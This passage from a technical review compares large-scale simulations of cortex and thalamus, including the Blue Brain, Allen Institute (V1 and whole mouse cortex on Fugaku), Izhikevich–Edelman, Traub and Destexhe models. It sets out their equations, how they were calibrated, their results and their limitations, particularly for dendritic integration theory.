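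About 4.1 billion of the synapses in the larger model belong to longer connections within and between the eight areas. Even so, the first simulations produced no activity at all, because the neurons still lacked most of their excitatory input. Isbister and colleagues replaced it with a randomly varying conductance *g* at each soma:

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g-g_0}{\tau} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{\tau}}\;\chi(t)$$

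The first term pulls *g* back toward its average, g₀, with time constant τ. The second adds random noise χ, and σ sets the size of the fluctuations. The noise is independent for each neuron. The average differs between nine populations (the excitatory and inhibitory cells of each layer, with only inhibitory cells in layer 1), while the ratio of σ to g₀ is the same for all of them. The nine averages and this ratio are the model's ten free parameters. Isbister and colleagues ruled out going back to change synapses or channels to make the network behave better.

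The team chose the ten values to reproduce the relative firing rates of the populations in living rats. Electrodes outside cells tend to miss quiet neurons and so overestimate average rates by an unknown amount. The team therefore tried targets from 10% to 100% of the recorded rates, along with different calcium levels and amounts of noise. They tested 72 combinations with a simulated whisker flick, and 21 gave responses with acceptable timing. They settled on 30% of the recorded rates and calcium at 1.05 mM, which is closer to the level in a living brain than the level used in the 2015 tests.

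Simulations of a block of seven columns, with about 210,000 neurons, recreated five experiments. Data from two of them, a whisker flick in anesthetized rats and whiskers actively touching an object in awake mice, helped to set the model's activity, so the model's matches with those two are weaker evidence of its accuracy than its results on the other three.

One group had used light to silence layer 4 pyramidal cells in living animals and found weaker responses in layers 2 and 3. The model reproduced this. Isbister and colleagues then cut only the direct connections from layer 4 to those layers, which nobody can do in an animal, and got almost the same result. The direct connections therefore seem to explain the effect, at least in the model.

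Another experiment, in mouse visual cortex, had activated a common class of inhibitory cell and measured how pyramidal cells responded to patterns of different contrast. The model reproduced the main changes, but a second class of inhibitory cell did not respond reliably to contrast in the model, although it did in the mice. The last experiment had tested how well inhibitory cells pick up signals from pyramidal cells. In real slices, stimulating ten pyramidal cells was enough. In the model, stimulating ten had almost no effect, but stimulating 1,000 produced clear signals. Isbister and colleagues had expected to need more cells because synapses are less reliable at the calcium level of a living brain, so the result is a prediction, not a replication.

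After a whisker flick, the simulated inhibitory cells in layer 4 still respond too late, and the excitatory cells in layers 4 and 5 respond a little too weakly. The full model is also less stable than the seven columns. At 30% of recorded rates, the setting used for the recreated experiments, all eight areas fell into network-wide bursts. At a target of 25% it stayed stable, but activity in some areas was almost perfectly correlated, mostly in brief episodes confined to layer 6. In living rats, similar episodes also involve layer 5.

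The stand-in input is a bigger problem than any of these for theories about the apical tuft. In a real brain, much of the missing input would reach the tufts from other cortical areas, but the model delivers all of it to the soma. Isbister and colleagues suggest spreading the input over the dendrites in future versions.

Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, report that one group needed about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes of the model's activity, which is about 860 times slower than real time. Many users run only the seven-column block. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* used it to study groups of neurons that fire together, and *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* used it to investigate which cells and connections produce the scalp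 signal that follows a whisker flick.

### Thalamic fibers that carry signals one way

Neither model contains a thalamus. Each has fibers that represent axons from the thalamus, and the modelers decide when those fibers fire. The 2015 circuit has 310 of these fibers, modeled on axons from the nucleus that relays whisker signals. Each contacts about 900 neurons, and together they supply about 1% of the synapses in the block. To simulate a whisker flick, Markram and colleagues made 60 fibers fire at once. Isbister and colleagues gave each active fiber a spike time drawn from recordings in living animals.

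The larger model adds fibers from the posterior medial nucleus, a higher-order part of the thalamus and so more relevant to dendritic integration theory. But nobody had the measurements needed to model these fibers' synapses, so Isbister and colleagues borrowed most of the synaptic properties from the relay nucleus. Their own check suggests that the modeled fibers excite layer 5 pyramidal cells too weakly compared with their other targets.

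In both models, the cortex's layer 5 and 6 cells fire, but no thalamic cell receives their spikes, so neither model has a thalamocortical loop. Blue Brain modeled the thalamus separately. In *Large-scale biophysically detailed model of somatosensory thalamocortical circuits in NetPyNE*, Borges, Moreira and colleagues (2022) used the modeling tool NetPyNE to rebuild the 2015 cortex as part of a thalamocortical circuit.

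### Criticisms and replies

One long-standing objection is that neurons don't connect just because their branches happen to meet. Markram and colleagues partly answered this by repeating an analysis from an electron microscope study, which had found more synapses per connection than simple overlap predicts. Their circuit gave a similar result because the pruning removes connections with few contacts. But later images of mouse cortex showed that some inhibitory cells connect selectively. One class puts its synapses on or near the soma, and another mostly contacts other inhibitory cells. Isbister and colleagues accept that unselective pruning can't produce this, so they built a second version of the wiring with this selectivity. Comparing the two versions showed that the wiring rule matters, as critics had argued, and gave an estimate of how much. After recalibration, responses to a whisker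 flick were much stronger in layers 2 and 3 and slightly weaker in layers 5 and 6, and they came later in every layer.

The use of young rats is another weakness. Their apical dendrites are thinner than an adult's, and signals in the 2015 model faded over a shorter distance than in adult recordings. In model cells with dendrites of adult thickness, the distance was close to the adult value. The builders also mix data from rats and mice, from young and adult animals, and from different cortical areas. Isbister and colleagues reply that all 19 data-driven models of rodent circuits in a recent review mix data in some way. That is a fair defense of their standards, but the mixing could still introduce errors, and they concede that they can't always predict its effects.

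Both models leave out glia and gap junctions, the direct electrical links between some neurons. The 2015 circuit also lacked blood vessels, neuromodulators and synapses that change with experience. Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment* reported Henry Markram's reply that the circuit was an imperfect first draft and that others could add detail as new experimental data came in. *A first draft of a digital brain* (2015), a post on neuroscientist Anil Seth's blog NeuroBanter, praised the effort but left open whether it would explain much about the brain.

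The complaint that the simulated cortex doesn't do anything is harder to answer. Before the 2015 circuit appeared, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung argued in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, published in Scientific American, that Blue Brain had no well-defined criterion for success. Chris Eliasmith, whose own brain model uses 2.5 million much simpler neurons, told Scientific American that the circuit was far more complex than the results it captured. Recreating published experiments partly answers Seung's objection, because a simulation can fail such a test, but it doesn't answer Eliasmith's, since a simpler model might pass the same tests. The circuit performs no task and has no behavior to get right or wrong. Isbister and colleagues list perception, task performance and dendritic processing among the questions they hope others will use the model to study.

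### The end of the project and the Open Brain Institute

The Blue Brain Project ran from 2005 to the end of 2024 at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Markram told The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* that it received 330 million Swiss francs from the government and involved about 1,100 people. The project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines "mission accomplished" as having overcome most of the major obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically. It adds that these models represent average tissue, not any particular animal's brain.

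EPFL's *Blue Brain at Neuroscience 2024* describes a preview of the project's public platform, with a mouse brain atlas, experimental data and tools for building models. In 2025 the Open Brain Institute, an independent nonprofit foundation, took over making the tools available. It offers virtual laboratories where researchers can build and run their own simulations. Isbister and colleagues have separately released their simulation software and the seven-column block, including the version with the rewired inhibitory cells.

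## Modelling mouse visual cortex and the whole mouse cortex: the Allen Institute models

Researchers at the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research center in Seattle, built a detailed model and a simpler model of the same circuit, which makes it possible to test whether the simpler one does as well. The circuit is the mouse's primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Billeh, Cai and colleagues (2020) describe both models in *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-Scale Models of Mouse Primary Visual Cortex*. The detailed model has branching neurons at its center, while the simpler one has the same wiring but consists entirely of point neurons.

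### One patch of cortex, built twice

The patch is a cylinder 845 micrometers in radius that runs through all the layers and holds 230,924 neurons. In the detailed version, the roughly 52,000 neurons within 400 micrometers of the center each have many compartments. The other 179,000, more than three quarters of the total, are leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which have no dendrites. This outer ring keeps the edge of the model away from the cells under study, because cells at the edge lack many of their normal neighbors and tend to behave oddly.

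Billeh and colleagues sorted the neurons into 17 classes. Layer 1 has a single inhibitory class. Each deeper layer (counting layers 2 and 3 as one) has one excitatory class and three inhibitory classes, which biologists tell apart by the genes Pvalb, Sst and Htr3a. Just over 100 neuron models represent these cells, so each model appears hundreds of times in the core on average.

According to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, every neuron in one version has an exact counterpart in the other, at the same position and with the same sources and targets. The point neurons are somewhat richer than the leaky integrate-and-fire kind:

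$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = -g\,(V - E_L) + I_{\text{syn}} + \sum_j I_j, \qquad \frac{dI_j}{dt} = -k_j I_j$$

I_syn is the current from synapses. Each spike changes the extra currents I_j by a fixed amount, and they then decay at rates k_j. These currents let a model cell fire more slowly as a long stimulus continues, as many real cells do. But the model cell still has only one voltage and no dendrites.

### Turning images into thalamic spikes

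Both versions can respond to any picture or film, because Billeh and colleagues put a model of the lateral geniculate nucleus in front of the cortex. It has 17,400 units, each of which watches a small part of the image. A unit's firing rate is roughly

$$r(t) = \Big[\, r_0 + \sum_{x}\sum_{s} K_{\text{space}}(x)\,K_{\text{time}}(s)\,S(x,\,t-s) \Big]_+$$

Here S is the brightness at position x a short time s ago, r₀ is the unit's resting rate, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. The first filter, K_space, sets which part of the image affects the unit and whether light or dark excites it. The second, K_time, sets the weight given to each recent moment. The program then produces random spikes at the rate r(t) and sends them to the cortex. Billeh and colleagues based the filters on recordings from the mouse thalamus.

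Many V1 cells respond more to motion in one direction than in the other. Billeh and colleagues gave model cells this preference by connecting each one to two neighboring groups of thalamic units, one with quick, brief responses and one with slower, longer ones. If a moving edge crosses the slow group first, both signals reach the cortical cell together. If it moves the other way, they arrive separately and have less effect.

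In this model, r(t) depends on the image but not on cortical activity, so the model, like the Blue Brain circuits, has thalamic input but no thalamocortical loop. One advantage over those circuits is that its input comes from an actual picture, whereas the Blue Brain modelers had to decide when each fiber fired. A second source of random spikes represents the rest of the brain.

### Wiring rules and adjusted weights

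Billeh and colleagues based their model's connections on published measurements of how often cells of one class connect to cells of another, whereas the Blue Brain team started from the points where branches touched and pruned some of them. In Billeh and colleagues' model, the probability of a connection falls with the horizontal distance between cells and is higher between excitatory cells with similar preferred orientations (the tilt of a line or edge that makes a cell fire most). The detailed version also has rules for where synapses sit on the dendrites. For example, Pvalb cells contact their targets near the soma, while Sst cells contact them farther out.

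Billeh and colleagues started with published synaptic strengths and adjusted them until each class fired at realistic rates, both with a blank screen and with a drifting grating, a pattern of moving stripes. They scaled all the synapses from one class to another together instead of tuning individual connections. Isbister and colleagues were much stricter and refused to change synapses to improve their network's behavior. Because Billeh and colleagues adjusted synapses to produce realistic firing rates, matching those rates is weaker evidence that their model is right.

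Connection rules based only on orientation did not give the cells realistic preferences for direction of motion. Billeh and colleagues had to make the strength of a synapse also depend on the two cells' preferred directions, and they offer this as a prediction for experimenters to test. After these adjustments, both versions came reasonably close to recordings from awake mice in firing rates and in selectivity for orientation and direction, though the match was better for some classes than for others.

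### What the dendrites added

The two versions had similar distributions of firing rates. For the questions Billeh and colleagues asked, the dendrites made little difference.

An earlier Allen Institute model, of 45,000 neurons in layer 4 of V1, supported a similar conclusion. Its builders compared it with much simpler versions. These still did well on many measurements, though their numerical results matched the experiments less closely. The rules for which cells connect, and how strongly, greatly affected the results.

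The detailed cells have dendrites with the right shape, but the dendrites are passive, so this result doesn't show that dendrites are unimportant to cortex. The cells come from the Allen Institute's collection of "perisomatic" models. The institute's *Perisomatic Single Neurons* explains that modelers took a cell's reconstructed shape, put all the ion channels at the soma, and used a genetic algorithm to fit the channel densities to the soma's response to a step of current. They then checked the fit with the other stimuli the real cell had received. Hay and colleagues had already found that a model with nearly passive dendrites can fit the soma's responses well, so the success of these fits is no evidence that real dendrites are passive. The comparison is therefore between passive dendrites and none, and adjusting the synaptic strengths can make up for much of that difference.

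The detailed version does show something that the point-neuron version can't. An electrode placed between cells picks up the local field potential, a slow voltage produced by currents entering and leaving many neurons. For a set of compartments at positions r_n, with a current I_n leaving each, the voltage at a point r is approximately

$$\phi(r) = \frac{1}{4\pi\sigma}\sum_n \frac{I_n}{|r - r_n|}$$

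where σ is the conductivity of the tissue. Current that enters a neuron has to leave it somewhere, so the currents I_n of each cell add up to zero. In a branching cell, current may enter at the tuft and leave near the soma, and the two contributions don't cancel because they come from different places. In a point neuron, everything happens in one place and the sum is zero.

Rimehaug, Stasik and colleagues (2023) used the detailed version to study these signals in *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations of primary visual cortex*. Billeh and colleagues' original model matched spikes better than it matched the pattern of currents across the layers. Adding feedback from a higher visual area improved the match, as the Allen Institute also notes in *Computational Modeling*. Changing the positions of synapses on the dendrites improved it too.

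Moving the synapses changed the currents but had only minor effects on firing rates. This matters for interpreting electrode recordings, because two models can produce similar firing rates even if their inputs arrive in different places. It also calls for caution in applying dendritic integration theory to these models, since a model in which input location hardly affects firing lacks the mechanism that the theory is about.

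### Putting the point-neuron version to work

Most attempts to get the model to perform tasks have used the point-neuron version, because it takes much less computing power to run and behaves similarly.

*Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations* (2024) examines why some cells in layers 2 and 3 become more excited and others less when the scene streaming past a moving mouse suddenly changes. One popular explanation is that the cortex compares visual input with a prediction sent from higher areas. The study simulated sudden changes in visual flow in a model with no higher areas, and both responses still appeared in the excitatory cells of layers 2 and 3. The main cause was competition between visual input and inhibition from neighboring cells. Excitatory cells in layers 5 and 6 didn't split into these two groups. The two opposite responses alone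 therefore don't prove that higher areas send predictions, although the result doesn't rule out such predictions in a real mouse.

In *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex enables brain-like robust and versatile visual processing*, Chen, Scherr and Maass (2022) trained the model to perform visual tasks. They kept the wiring diagram of the point-neuron version's core and adjusted the synaptic strengths by gradient descent, the method used to train artificial neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each strength would affect the error, then moves every strength a little in the direction that reduces it. Because a spike is all-or-none, there is no useful slope to follow, so they replaced the spike threshold with a smooth curve when computing the changes. They read the model's decisions from groups of excitatory cells in layer 5.

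The trained network learned five tasks, including distinguishing gratings with slightly different tilts, recognizing handwritten digits, and detecting when one natural image had replaced another. Some of these tasks require the network to retain information from a moment earlier. It was also more robust to noise in the images than the conventional image-recognition networks it was compared with.

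This partly answers the complaint that a reconstructed cortex doesn't do anything, since the wiring of V1, with trained weights, can support several kinds of visual judgment. But this training needs a very large number of simulated trials, which is one reason to use point neurons. Training also replaces the biologically estimated connection strengths with ones that solve the tasks, and these may differ from the brain's. Training a network directly on neural recordings has a different standard of success.

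### The whole mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese collaborators moved from simulating one visual area to simulating the entire mouse cortex. *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation* (Kuriyama, Akira and colleagues, 2025), presented at a supercomputing conference, describes a model with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The model ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, and the largest run used 145,728 of its 158,976 nodes, the small computers that make up the machine.

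Every neuron in this model has branches. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's side of the project, told GeekWire (2025) that each neuron has hundreds of compartments. The model averages about 2,900 synapses per neuron, roughly half the number Markram and colleagues estimated for the young rat's touch cortex.

The Allen Institute supplied the cells from its Cell Types Database and the wiring from its Connectivity Atlas, which covers the model's 86 regions. To make such an atlas, researchers inject a tracer into one region of a mouse's brain and photograph where the labeled axons go. Repeating this across many animals shows how strongly one region projects to another, but not which cell contacts which, so a program has to fill that in. Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*, part of the documentation for the simulator that ran the model, explains that the accompanying network builder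 places each synapse at random within rules the modeler sets. The resulting model is a statistical mouse cortex with plausible long-range wiring, but its individual connections don't match those of any particular mouse.

The same document lists constant current as the only supported input. The released software cannot play spike trains into the network, and it does not accept the "virtual" cells that modelers normally use to represent the thalamus. If the Fugaku run had the same limits, a steady current kept the neurons active, and their only other input came from one another. That would fit the institute's description of its published animation as the cortex in a "resting state". In an animal, though, resting activity also depends on a working thalamus and brainstem.

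The full run took no more than 32 seconds to compute one second of cortical activity. Arkhipov said that models this detailed, even much smaller ones, commonly run thousands of times slower than real time. Fugaku's 48 processor cores per node help explain the speed, since each core had only between one and two neurons to simulate in the largest run. Each neuron also takes less computation than its hundreds of compartments suggest, because it has channels only at the soma. The program solves the demanding channel equations there and computes only leak, synaptic and axial currents in the remaining compartments.

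### Passive dendrites and a missing thalamus

The Fugaku neurons lack the dendritic mechanisms described by Larkum and colleagues, so they cannot produce BAC firing. Neulite's *Publication* specifies that the simulation used the perisomatic model, the same kind of cell as in the V1 core. A Japanese-language release from the University of Electro-Communications (2025) could suggest otherwise, because it mentions 15 types of ion channel and changing calcium levels inside each cell, but the channels and the calcium that affects them are at the soma.

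The synapses don't make up for this. Neulite supports a single type, in which the conductance rises and falls along a fixed curve after each spike:

$$g(t) \propto e^{-t/\tau_{\text{decay}}} - e^{-t/\tau_{\text{rise}}}, \qquad I = g(t)\,(E - V)$$

As the dendrite's voltage V approaches the synapse's reversal voltage E, each further excitatory input delivers less current. Two inputs to the same passive branch therefore have a combined effect slightly smaller than the sum of their separate effects, but apical–somatic coupling requires a combined response much larger than the sum. This synapse model also omits the glutamate receptors in real tufts that pass more current as the voltage rises, which helps the tufts' thin branches produce local spikes.

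The Allen Institute publishes "all-active" models of some cells, which also have channels in the dendrites. Putting them into the whole-cortex model would require changes to the simulator and far more computing per neuron. Even then, it would be unclear whether those cells pass the paired test for BAC firing.

The whole-cortex model lacks even the one-way thalamic input that the V1 model has. Arkhipov stressed to GeekWire that the cortex is only part of the brain, with about 10 million of a mouse's roughly 70 million neurons. In the mouse experiment that Aru and colleagues describe, the primary touch area activated the secondary one only while the thalamic nucleus between them was working. In the simulation, the 86 regions can influence one another only directly through the cortex, so their activity could resemble that of a connected cortex even if the signals took the wrong route.

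### What Arkhipov says the simulation establishes

The Allen Institute's announcement suggests that the model could help researchers understand "cognition and consciousness". Arkhipov was more careful, telling GeekWire that building a brain model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete ..." The achievement was showing that a simulation of this size is technically feasible. He named three gaps: the connections don't change with experience, there are no neuromodulators, and the sensory input is not very detailed. He said modelers could approximate some of this now, but much better models would need far more data.

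The same caution applies to his estimate that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. A model that fits in memory may still run slowly. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of macaque activity would take between five and six hours. Later machines will shorten that, and *CerebroSim* (2026) already describes a simulator working at the scale of 100 trillion synapses.

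Faster computers won't provide the missing measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Arkhipov, note that data on wiring and activity from the same animal are exceptionally rare. They want more experiments in which researchers switch particular cells on or off and observe the effects. The achievements that Neulite's developers list for the Fugaku paper concern size, detail and computing efficiency, and don't include a match with recordings from a mouse. For now, this model is therefore much less well tested than the earlier model of a small patch of visual cortex.

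## Connecting cortex and thalamus in both directions: the Izhikevich–Edelman model and others

The Blue Brain and Allen Institute models of cortex send nothing back to a model thalamus. Other researchers had been simulating complete thalamocortical loops since the 1990s, with simpler neurons or far fewer of them. In *Neural dynamics in a model of the thalamocortical system* (1997), Lumer, Edelman and Tononi studied how layers and loops give rise to fast synchronous rhythms. In a companion paper, they disturbed the timing of spikes to test the role of synchrony. Giulio Tononi later developed integrated information theory, and Gerald Edelman built a much larger thalamocortical model with Eugene Izhikevich.

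### A detailed column with a thalamus attached

*Single-column thalamocortical network model exhibiting gamma oscillations, sleep spindles, and epileptogenic bursts* (Traub and colleagues, 2005) takes the opposite approach, using a small network of elaborate cells. The network has 3,560 neurons, each with a soma, branching dendrites and part of an axon. Some of the deep pyramidal cells have long apical dendrites with tufts, and the thalamus has both relay and reticular cells. The code's entry in the public archive ModelDB, *A single column thalamocortical network model (Traub et al 2005)*, lists 11 kinds of ion current, including the M-current, which acetylcholine acts on.

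Traub and colleagues' network produced sleep spindles, several kinds of seizure-like burst, and lasting gamma rhythms (fast oscillations, typically above 30 cycles per second). The gamma rhythms appeared to depend on gap junctions between the axons of cortical cells. They acknowledged "many arbitrary choices" and wrote that modelers could proceed only "through a state of denial that any of the difficulties need be fatal."

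Some of the difficulties showed up when others ran the code. Open Source Brain's *Thalamocortical network* documents attempts to reproduce the published results, partly with parameters that Roger Traub supplied. In one of the original tests, a current pulse in the apical dendrite of a tufted cell had made the soma burst. The article didn't give the size of the pulse, so the testers estimated it, but with their estimate the soma stayed silent. It burst only when they tripled the pulse and injected a steady 1 nA into the soma. When they halved the somatic current or returned the pulse to its estimated size, the burst disappeared. So the cell combines input from its two ends, but only under strong stimulation.

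The testers also stimulated the thalamic relay cells. In the original program, the pyramidal cells of layers 5 and 6 didn't respond, and in a version translated for another simulator, no cortical cells did. Layer 6 pyramidal cells are the ones that project back to the thalamus, so at these settings a signal from the thalamus may reach the cortex but never returns, even though the program contains the wiring for a loop. In the original program, a little extra current into the deep cells made them respond.

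Disconnecting the thalamus doesn't cleanly show what it contributes either. In the original code, doing so also removes most of the slow glutamate input that one type of upper-layer pyramidal cell receives from other cortical cells, probably because of a programming error. Comparing the model with and without its thalamus would therefore mix the two effects.

### A human outline, a cat's circuit and a rat's cells

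Izhikevich and Edelman (2008), in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, simulated one million neurons with almost half a billion synapses. They began with the thalamus and cortex because they considered this system necessary for human consciousness. They combined data from three species because they couldn't get all the data they needed from one.

The model's overall shape and long-range wiring came from human brains. Diffusion tensor imaging, a type of MRI, shows the paths of large fiber bundles through the brain's white matter. Izhikevich and Edelman used scans of two brains, one Izhikevich's own. They placed model neurons along the folded surface of the cortex and connected distant areas along the scanned paths. To avoid spreading a million neurons too thinly, they shrank the model brain fourfold, to 40 millimeters across. Each fiber's length set its signal delay, which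 was as long as 20 milliseconds. The scans missed small bundles, so the model lacks them.

Izhikevich and Edelman based the local circuit on detailed reconstructions of neurons in the cat's visual cortex, and used essentially the same circuit in every area. It has eight types of excitatory cell and nine types of inhibitory cell. The thalamus brings the total to 22 by adding five types: excitatory cells and inhibitory interneurons in the specific nuclei, the same pair in the non-specific nuclei, and the reticular cells. The firing pattern of each type matches recordings from neurons in slices of rat brain.

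The Izhikevich–Edelman model is one of the few simulations of its size to include a non-specific thalamus, the part of the thalamus most important to dendritic integration theory. But Izhikevich and Edelman modeled the axons of all their thalamic cells on those of the lateral geniculate nucleus, a specific nucleus. The model's non-specific cells may therefore lack the wide, superficial projections of real matrix cells.

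### Two variables per compartment

Each model neuron has a voltage v and a recovery variable u. Whyte and colleagues use the same equations for several cell types in their model of perception:

$$C\frac{dv}{dt} = k(v-v_r)(v-v_t) - u + I, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = a\,[\,b(v-v_r) - u\,]$$

Here C is the capacitance, v_r the resting voltage, v_t the threshold without other influences, and I the incoming current. When v reaches the peak of a spike, at about +50 mV, the program records the spike, resets v to a value c and adds an amount d to u.

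The product k(v − v_r)(v − v_t) replaces the channels that start a spike in a Hodgkin–Huxley model. It is negative between v_r and v_t, so the voltage falls back toward rest. It is positive above v_t and grows with v, so the voltage climbs faster and faster. The variable u represents slower currents that usually oppose firing.

Suppose v_r is −60 mV, v_t is −40 mV and k is 0.7 picoamperes (pA) per square millivolt. The product k(v − v_r)(v − v_t) is most negative at v = −50 mV, where it equals −70 pA. While u is zero, a steady input of 60 pA never makes the cell fire, but 100 pA does. If the spike adds 50 pA to u, this cancels half the input, and the cell does not fire again until u has decayed below 30 pA. With other parameter values, the same equations produce bursts or steady rapid firing.

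This makes the model phenomenological, meaning it reproduces how a recorded cell fires but not the currents that cause the firing. It runs quickly, but a researcher can't use it to test what happens when a drug blocks the M-current, because the model doesn't include that current.

Izhikevich and Edelman used these equations for every dendritic compartment as well as for the soma, so each compartment can fire its own spike. A cell has at least one apical compartment in each layer that its apical dendrite reaches, and no compartment has more than 40 synapses. One excitatory input usually raises the voltage of its compartment by less than 10 mV and that of the soma by less than 1 mV. When three or four synapses at maximum strength act together on the same compartment, it can fire, and the spike can travel to the soma and cause a spike or a burst there. Similar inputs arriving at different compartments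 have less effect. Spikes also travel from the soma into the dendrites.

In the Izhikevich–Edelman model, dendritic spikes interact with somatic ones, whereas the dendrites in the whole-cortex simulation that ran on Fugaku 17 years later are passive. But the article doesn't show backpropagation-activated calcium (BAC) firing, because the model's equations contain no calcium current and the article reports no test that paired apical and somatic input.

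### Activity that outlasts its cause

Izhikevich and Edelman first tested whether the network could stay active without any input. Silent neurons send no signals, so the researchers started each run with a few random spikes. The activity died out within seconds. It still died out when they used more starting spikes, different synaptic strengths, or a larger network of up to 10 million neurons.

They then had every synapse release transmitter at random, on average once a second, as real synapses sometimes do without a spike. Since each neuron has nearly 500 synapses, it received several hundred of these small inputs per second. Meanwhile, the excitatory synapses changed through spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule that strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving compartment and weakens it if the sending neuron fires shortly after. Because the rule applies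 to compartments, synapses could change even in a cell whose soma was silent. Simulated dopamine controlled how quickly the changes built up.

After 30 minutes of model time, Izhikevich and Edelman switched off the random release, and the network stayed active. When they switched it off sooner, the activity faded, though more slowly the longer the release had lasted. They ran the network for another 30 minutes without random release and used its final state to start most of the later experiments. One second of activity took a minute to compute on 60 processors, so this hour of preparation would have taken two and a half days.

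Izhikevich and Edelman attribute the self-sustaining activity to plasticity. Signals take different times to reach different targets, and the timing rule strengthens synapses whose signals arrive just before the target fires. The rule therefore favors groups of neurons that fire in a fixed sequence instead of all at once, and these sequences can keep triggering one another. The activity sustained itself only in networks of more than 10,000 neurons.

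### One extra spike

With no noise, two runs from the same starting state should be identical, so Izhikevich and Edelman could measure the effect of a single change. They added one spike to one pyramidal cell in layer 2/3 of the frontal cortex. For the first few hundred milliseconds, the overall electrical activity looked almost the same as in the run without the extra spike. Then the spike's effects spread until they had changed the firing of every neuron.

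On average, the activity took 400 milliseconds to differ from the original by one standard deviation. Removing a spike had the same effect as adding one, and neither the type of neuron nor its location made a significant difference. Larger networks diverged faster. A single extra synaptic input, too weak to count as a spike, took longer to spread and often had no effect.

Izhikevich and Edelman offered two interpretations without choosing between them. Individual spikes may be too volatile to matter, so that only the statistics of firing are worth studying, or every spike may help determine what the brain does at a given moment. For the second, they cited experiments in which people noticed the stimulation of a single touch fiber, and others in which stimulating a single cortical neuron changed rats' responses.

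Those experiments show that one cell can affect perception or behavior, but not that one spike reorganizes the cortex. The simulation can't settle whether this happens in an animal either, because it has no sensory input. In an animal, a strong stimulus might produce much the same response whatever state the cortex had drifted into. Ramezanian-Panahi and colleagues list the sensitivity as a shortcoming of the model, but it is one only if real cortex is less sensitive.

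If real cortex is this sensitive, nobody could make a simulation follow a particular brain spike for spike, because a single error would ruin the match in under half a second. A simulation could still share the brain's typical patterns of activity and its responses to stimuli, which are more reasonable to test.

### Different rhythms from the same local circuit

Pyramidal cells in the self-sustaining network fired two or three times a second. Basket cells, a fast-firing inhibitory type, averaged from 7 to more than 20 spikes a second, depending on their layer, and generated strong local gamma rhythms of 40 to 50 cycles per second. These rhythms were out of step from place to place, so they nearly canceled out over an area a centimeter wide. This is consistent with real recordings, where gamma looks weaker at the scalp than inside the brain.

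Slower rhythms, at 1 to 3 and about 10 cycles per second, dominated the network as a whole. The first range is typical of sleep and the second of an awake but idle cortex, so the model doesn't clearly match either state. Waves of activity up to a centimeter across also appeared, moved at about 0.1 meters per second, and vanished. That speed is close to those measured in brain slices and in the visual cortex of anesthetized rats, but slower than in monkeys' motor cortex.

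The regions differed even though their local circuits were the same. Those corresponding to motor and touch cortex, for example, had a strong rhythm of about 20 cycles per second. Izhikevich and Edelman conclude that the differences must come largely from the white-matter connections, since the uniform circuit rules out differences in local wiring. Plasticity may have amplified the effect, since it had an hour to reshape the synapses.

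Finally, they calculated the signal an fMRI scanner would detect over several minutes. They kept only slow fluctuations, with periods of 10 to 100 seconds, and compared each part of the cortex with the posterior cingulate, a region near the midline. The signal in some regions rose and fell with the signal there, while in others it did the opposite, forming anticorrelated clusters similar to those in resting people. Earlier theoretical work on how network structure shapes such signals had produced similar patterns, so the match is better evidence for the model's large-scale wiring than for its cells or dendrites.

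### What the shortcuts cost

The model has far fewer synapses per neuron than real cortex. Markram and colleagues' estimate for young rats works out at roughly 5,900 per neuron, about 12 times the model's number. With so few inputs per cell, each input needs a stronger effect, which may exaggerate the influence of a single spike. The model also uses a cat's visual circuit everywhere, which helped to explain the regional rhythms but gives the frontal cortex the wiring of an area specialized for vision.

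The model's lack of senses is more serious. Its firing rates, waves and slow fluctuations resemble those of a brain at rest, but many different networks might produce them. Izhikevich and Edelman wrote that they were still checking whether the model responded to input as a mammal's cortex does. In a lecture abstract, *Large scale model of the human brain* (2009), Izhikevich promised results on strokes, tumors and the effects of sleep rhythms on memory. According to a page from their institute, *large brain simulations*, a version without plasticity reached the size of a human brain.

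None of the experiments in the 2008 article removed the thalamus or cut the path back to it, so they also don't show what the loop contributed. The rhythms and the self-sustained activity might have continued after either change.

### Self-sustained activity with 20 neurons

Much simpler networks can also keep themselves active. *Self-sustained asynchronous irregular states and Up–Down states* (Destexhe, 2009) used two-variable point neurons, similar to Izhikevich's, and fixed synapses. Each network received random input for 50 milliseconds and then none. A network of just ten thalamic relay cells and ten reticular cells kept firing irregularly for as long as 100 seconds, the longest run.

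Thalamic cells fire a burst, called a rebound burst, when inhibition ends. This allows a repeating cycle in which relay cells excite reticular cells, the reticular cells inhibit the relay cells, and the relay cells rebound and start the cycle again.

A cortical network without rebound cells needed about 1,800 neurons to sustain its activity. When 5% of its excitatory neurons could rebound, 300 neurons were enough, and with 20%, 100 were enough. Strong adaptation, in which a cell fires more slowly the longer it has been active, had the opposite effect and silenced networks within a few seconds.

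Destexhe then connected 2,000 cortical neurons to 200 thalamic ones in both directions. With strong adaptation, the cortex still fell silent, but the thalamus kept firing and soon restarted it, so active and silent periods alternated. With weak adaptation, the cortex stayed active. The thalamus made a clear difference, because the same cortex on its own would have stayed silent. But Destexhe got the same alternation by replacing the thalamus with a second, smaller layer of cortex that included rebound cells, and real slices of cortex alternate without any thalamus.

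These networks can be this small because their synapses are unrealistically strong. One excitatory input can raise a resting cell's voltage by 11 mV, and cortical cells in the continuously active network fired about 44 times a second, compared with 1 to 20 in awake animals. The network also leaves out the non-specific nuclei and the pathway from layer 5 to the thalamus. Even so, 20 point neurons can sustain irregular activity, so the sustained activity in Izhikevich and Edelman's network is only weak evidence that it resembles a brain.

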